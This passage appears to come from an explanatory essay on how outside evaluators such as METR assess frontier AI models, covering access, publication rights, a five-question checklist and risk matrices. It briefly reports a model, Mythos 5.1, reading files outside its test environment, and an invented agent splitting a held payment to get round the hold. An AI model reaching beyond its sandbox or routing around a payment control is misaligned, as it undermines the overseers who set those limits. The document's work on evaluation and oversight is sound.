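Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but it wrote in the September system card that outside evaluators' input also informs its risk assessments and launch decisions. METR, for example, had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1, with access to the model's visible reasoning. METR also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one Anthropic employee.

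METR found the model especially strong at tasks with a clear measure of success, but below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement. It tentatively concluded that these abilities were not enough to automate AI research or accelerate it drastically. It also said the work was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

Outsiders can also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. Another testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it.

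Eleven days after that card appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn much more than METR could from one interview. Someone who sits in on meetings about a release may hear that a safeguard is off, as the invented company's product manager did. But if the company decides which risks to test for, access alone does not give evaluators a part in identifying them. The pledge would do more for risk identification if evaluators could add risks to the company's test list and require a written answer.

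Outside reviewers need to be free to publish their findings. When METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it allowed METR to say that the review was taking place. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

### A checklist for judging an exercise

Koessler and Schuett include checklists among the techniques for evaluating risks, because they let people throughout a company make routine decisions without calling in a specialist each time. The five questions below are for judging an exercise rather than a product, and an outsider can answer them from a good written record. The last column applies them to the survey on Opus 4.6, which METR's review documents unusually well.

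| Question | What a good record contains | The Opus 4.6 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part, by role? | Each person's job, field and experience of the product | **Partly.** METR asked for a better account of what access the 16 employees had to the model, and for how long. |
| Did anyone keep the first answers? | Every answer from before any discussion | **Partly.** Anthropic published how many people had first answered differently. |
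| Does the record include lone and dissenting views? | Every item that only one person raised, and every disagreement that remained | **Not at first.** The report's summary left out one person who had not accepted the majority's answer. |
| Did people explain their changes? | A reason from each person who changed an answer | **Partly.** Anthropic gave one general explanation for all five. |
| Did each serious risk lead to a decision with an owner? | The decision, the person responsible and a date for checking it | **Mostly.** The answers fed into a decision about safeguards, which Anthropic's policy assigns to senior officers. |

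The third row is the most serious. Anthropic had written that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It told METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly said so. The company thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR replied that the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who had not directly answered, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Without the record of first answers, nobody outside the company would have known to ask about this.

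A risk assessment can get poor marks and still reach the right conclusion. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Good marks also don't guarantee that a list of risks is complete, since sixteen AI researchers could keep perfect records and still miss a danger that a biologist would have seen at once.

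To answer the last question, a company has to decide which risks are serious. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend using risk matrices, which are grids with likelihood on one axis and size of harm on the other. The company decides in advance which cells require action. Wide categories can hide large differences. If one cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from $1 million to $100 million, it can hold one risk with an expected loss of $10,000 and another with an expected loss of $10 million. A company should therefore write the panel's estimates beside each entry, including conflicting ones.

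Two lines of the invented company's record might look like this:

| Risk | Decision | Owner | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent splits a held payment into smaller ones | Treat all payments on one invoice as a single payment | Head of engineering | Before release |
| Nobody approves the agent's purchases or code | Leave the approval step off | Product team | None |

The first line gives the board something to check. The second records a decision but doesn't name anyone who has to defend it or set a date to review it. The systems administrator's firm, which gave the agent an administrator's password, would probably want to know who made the decision.
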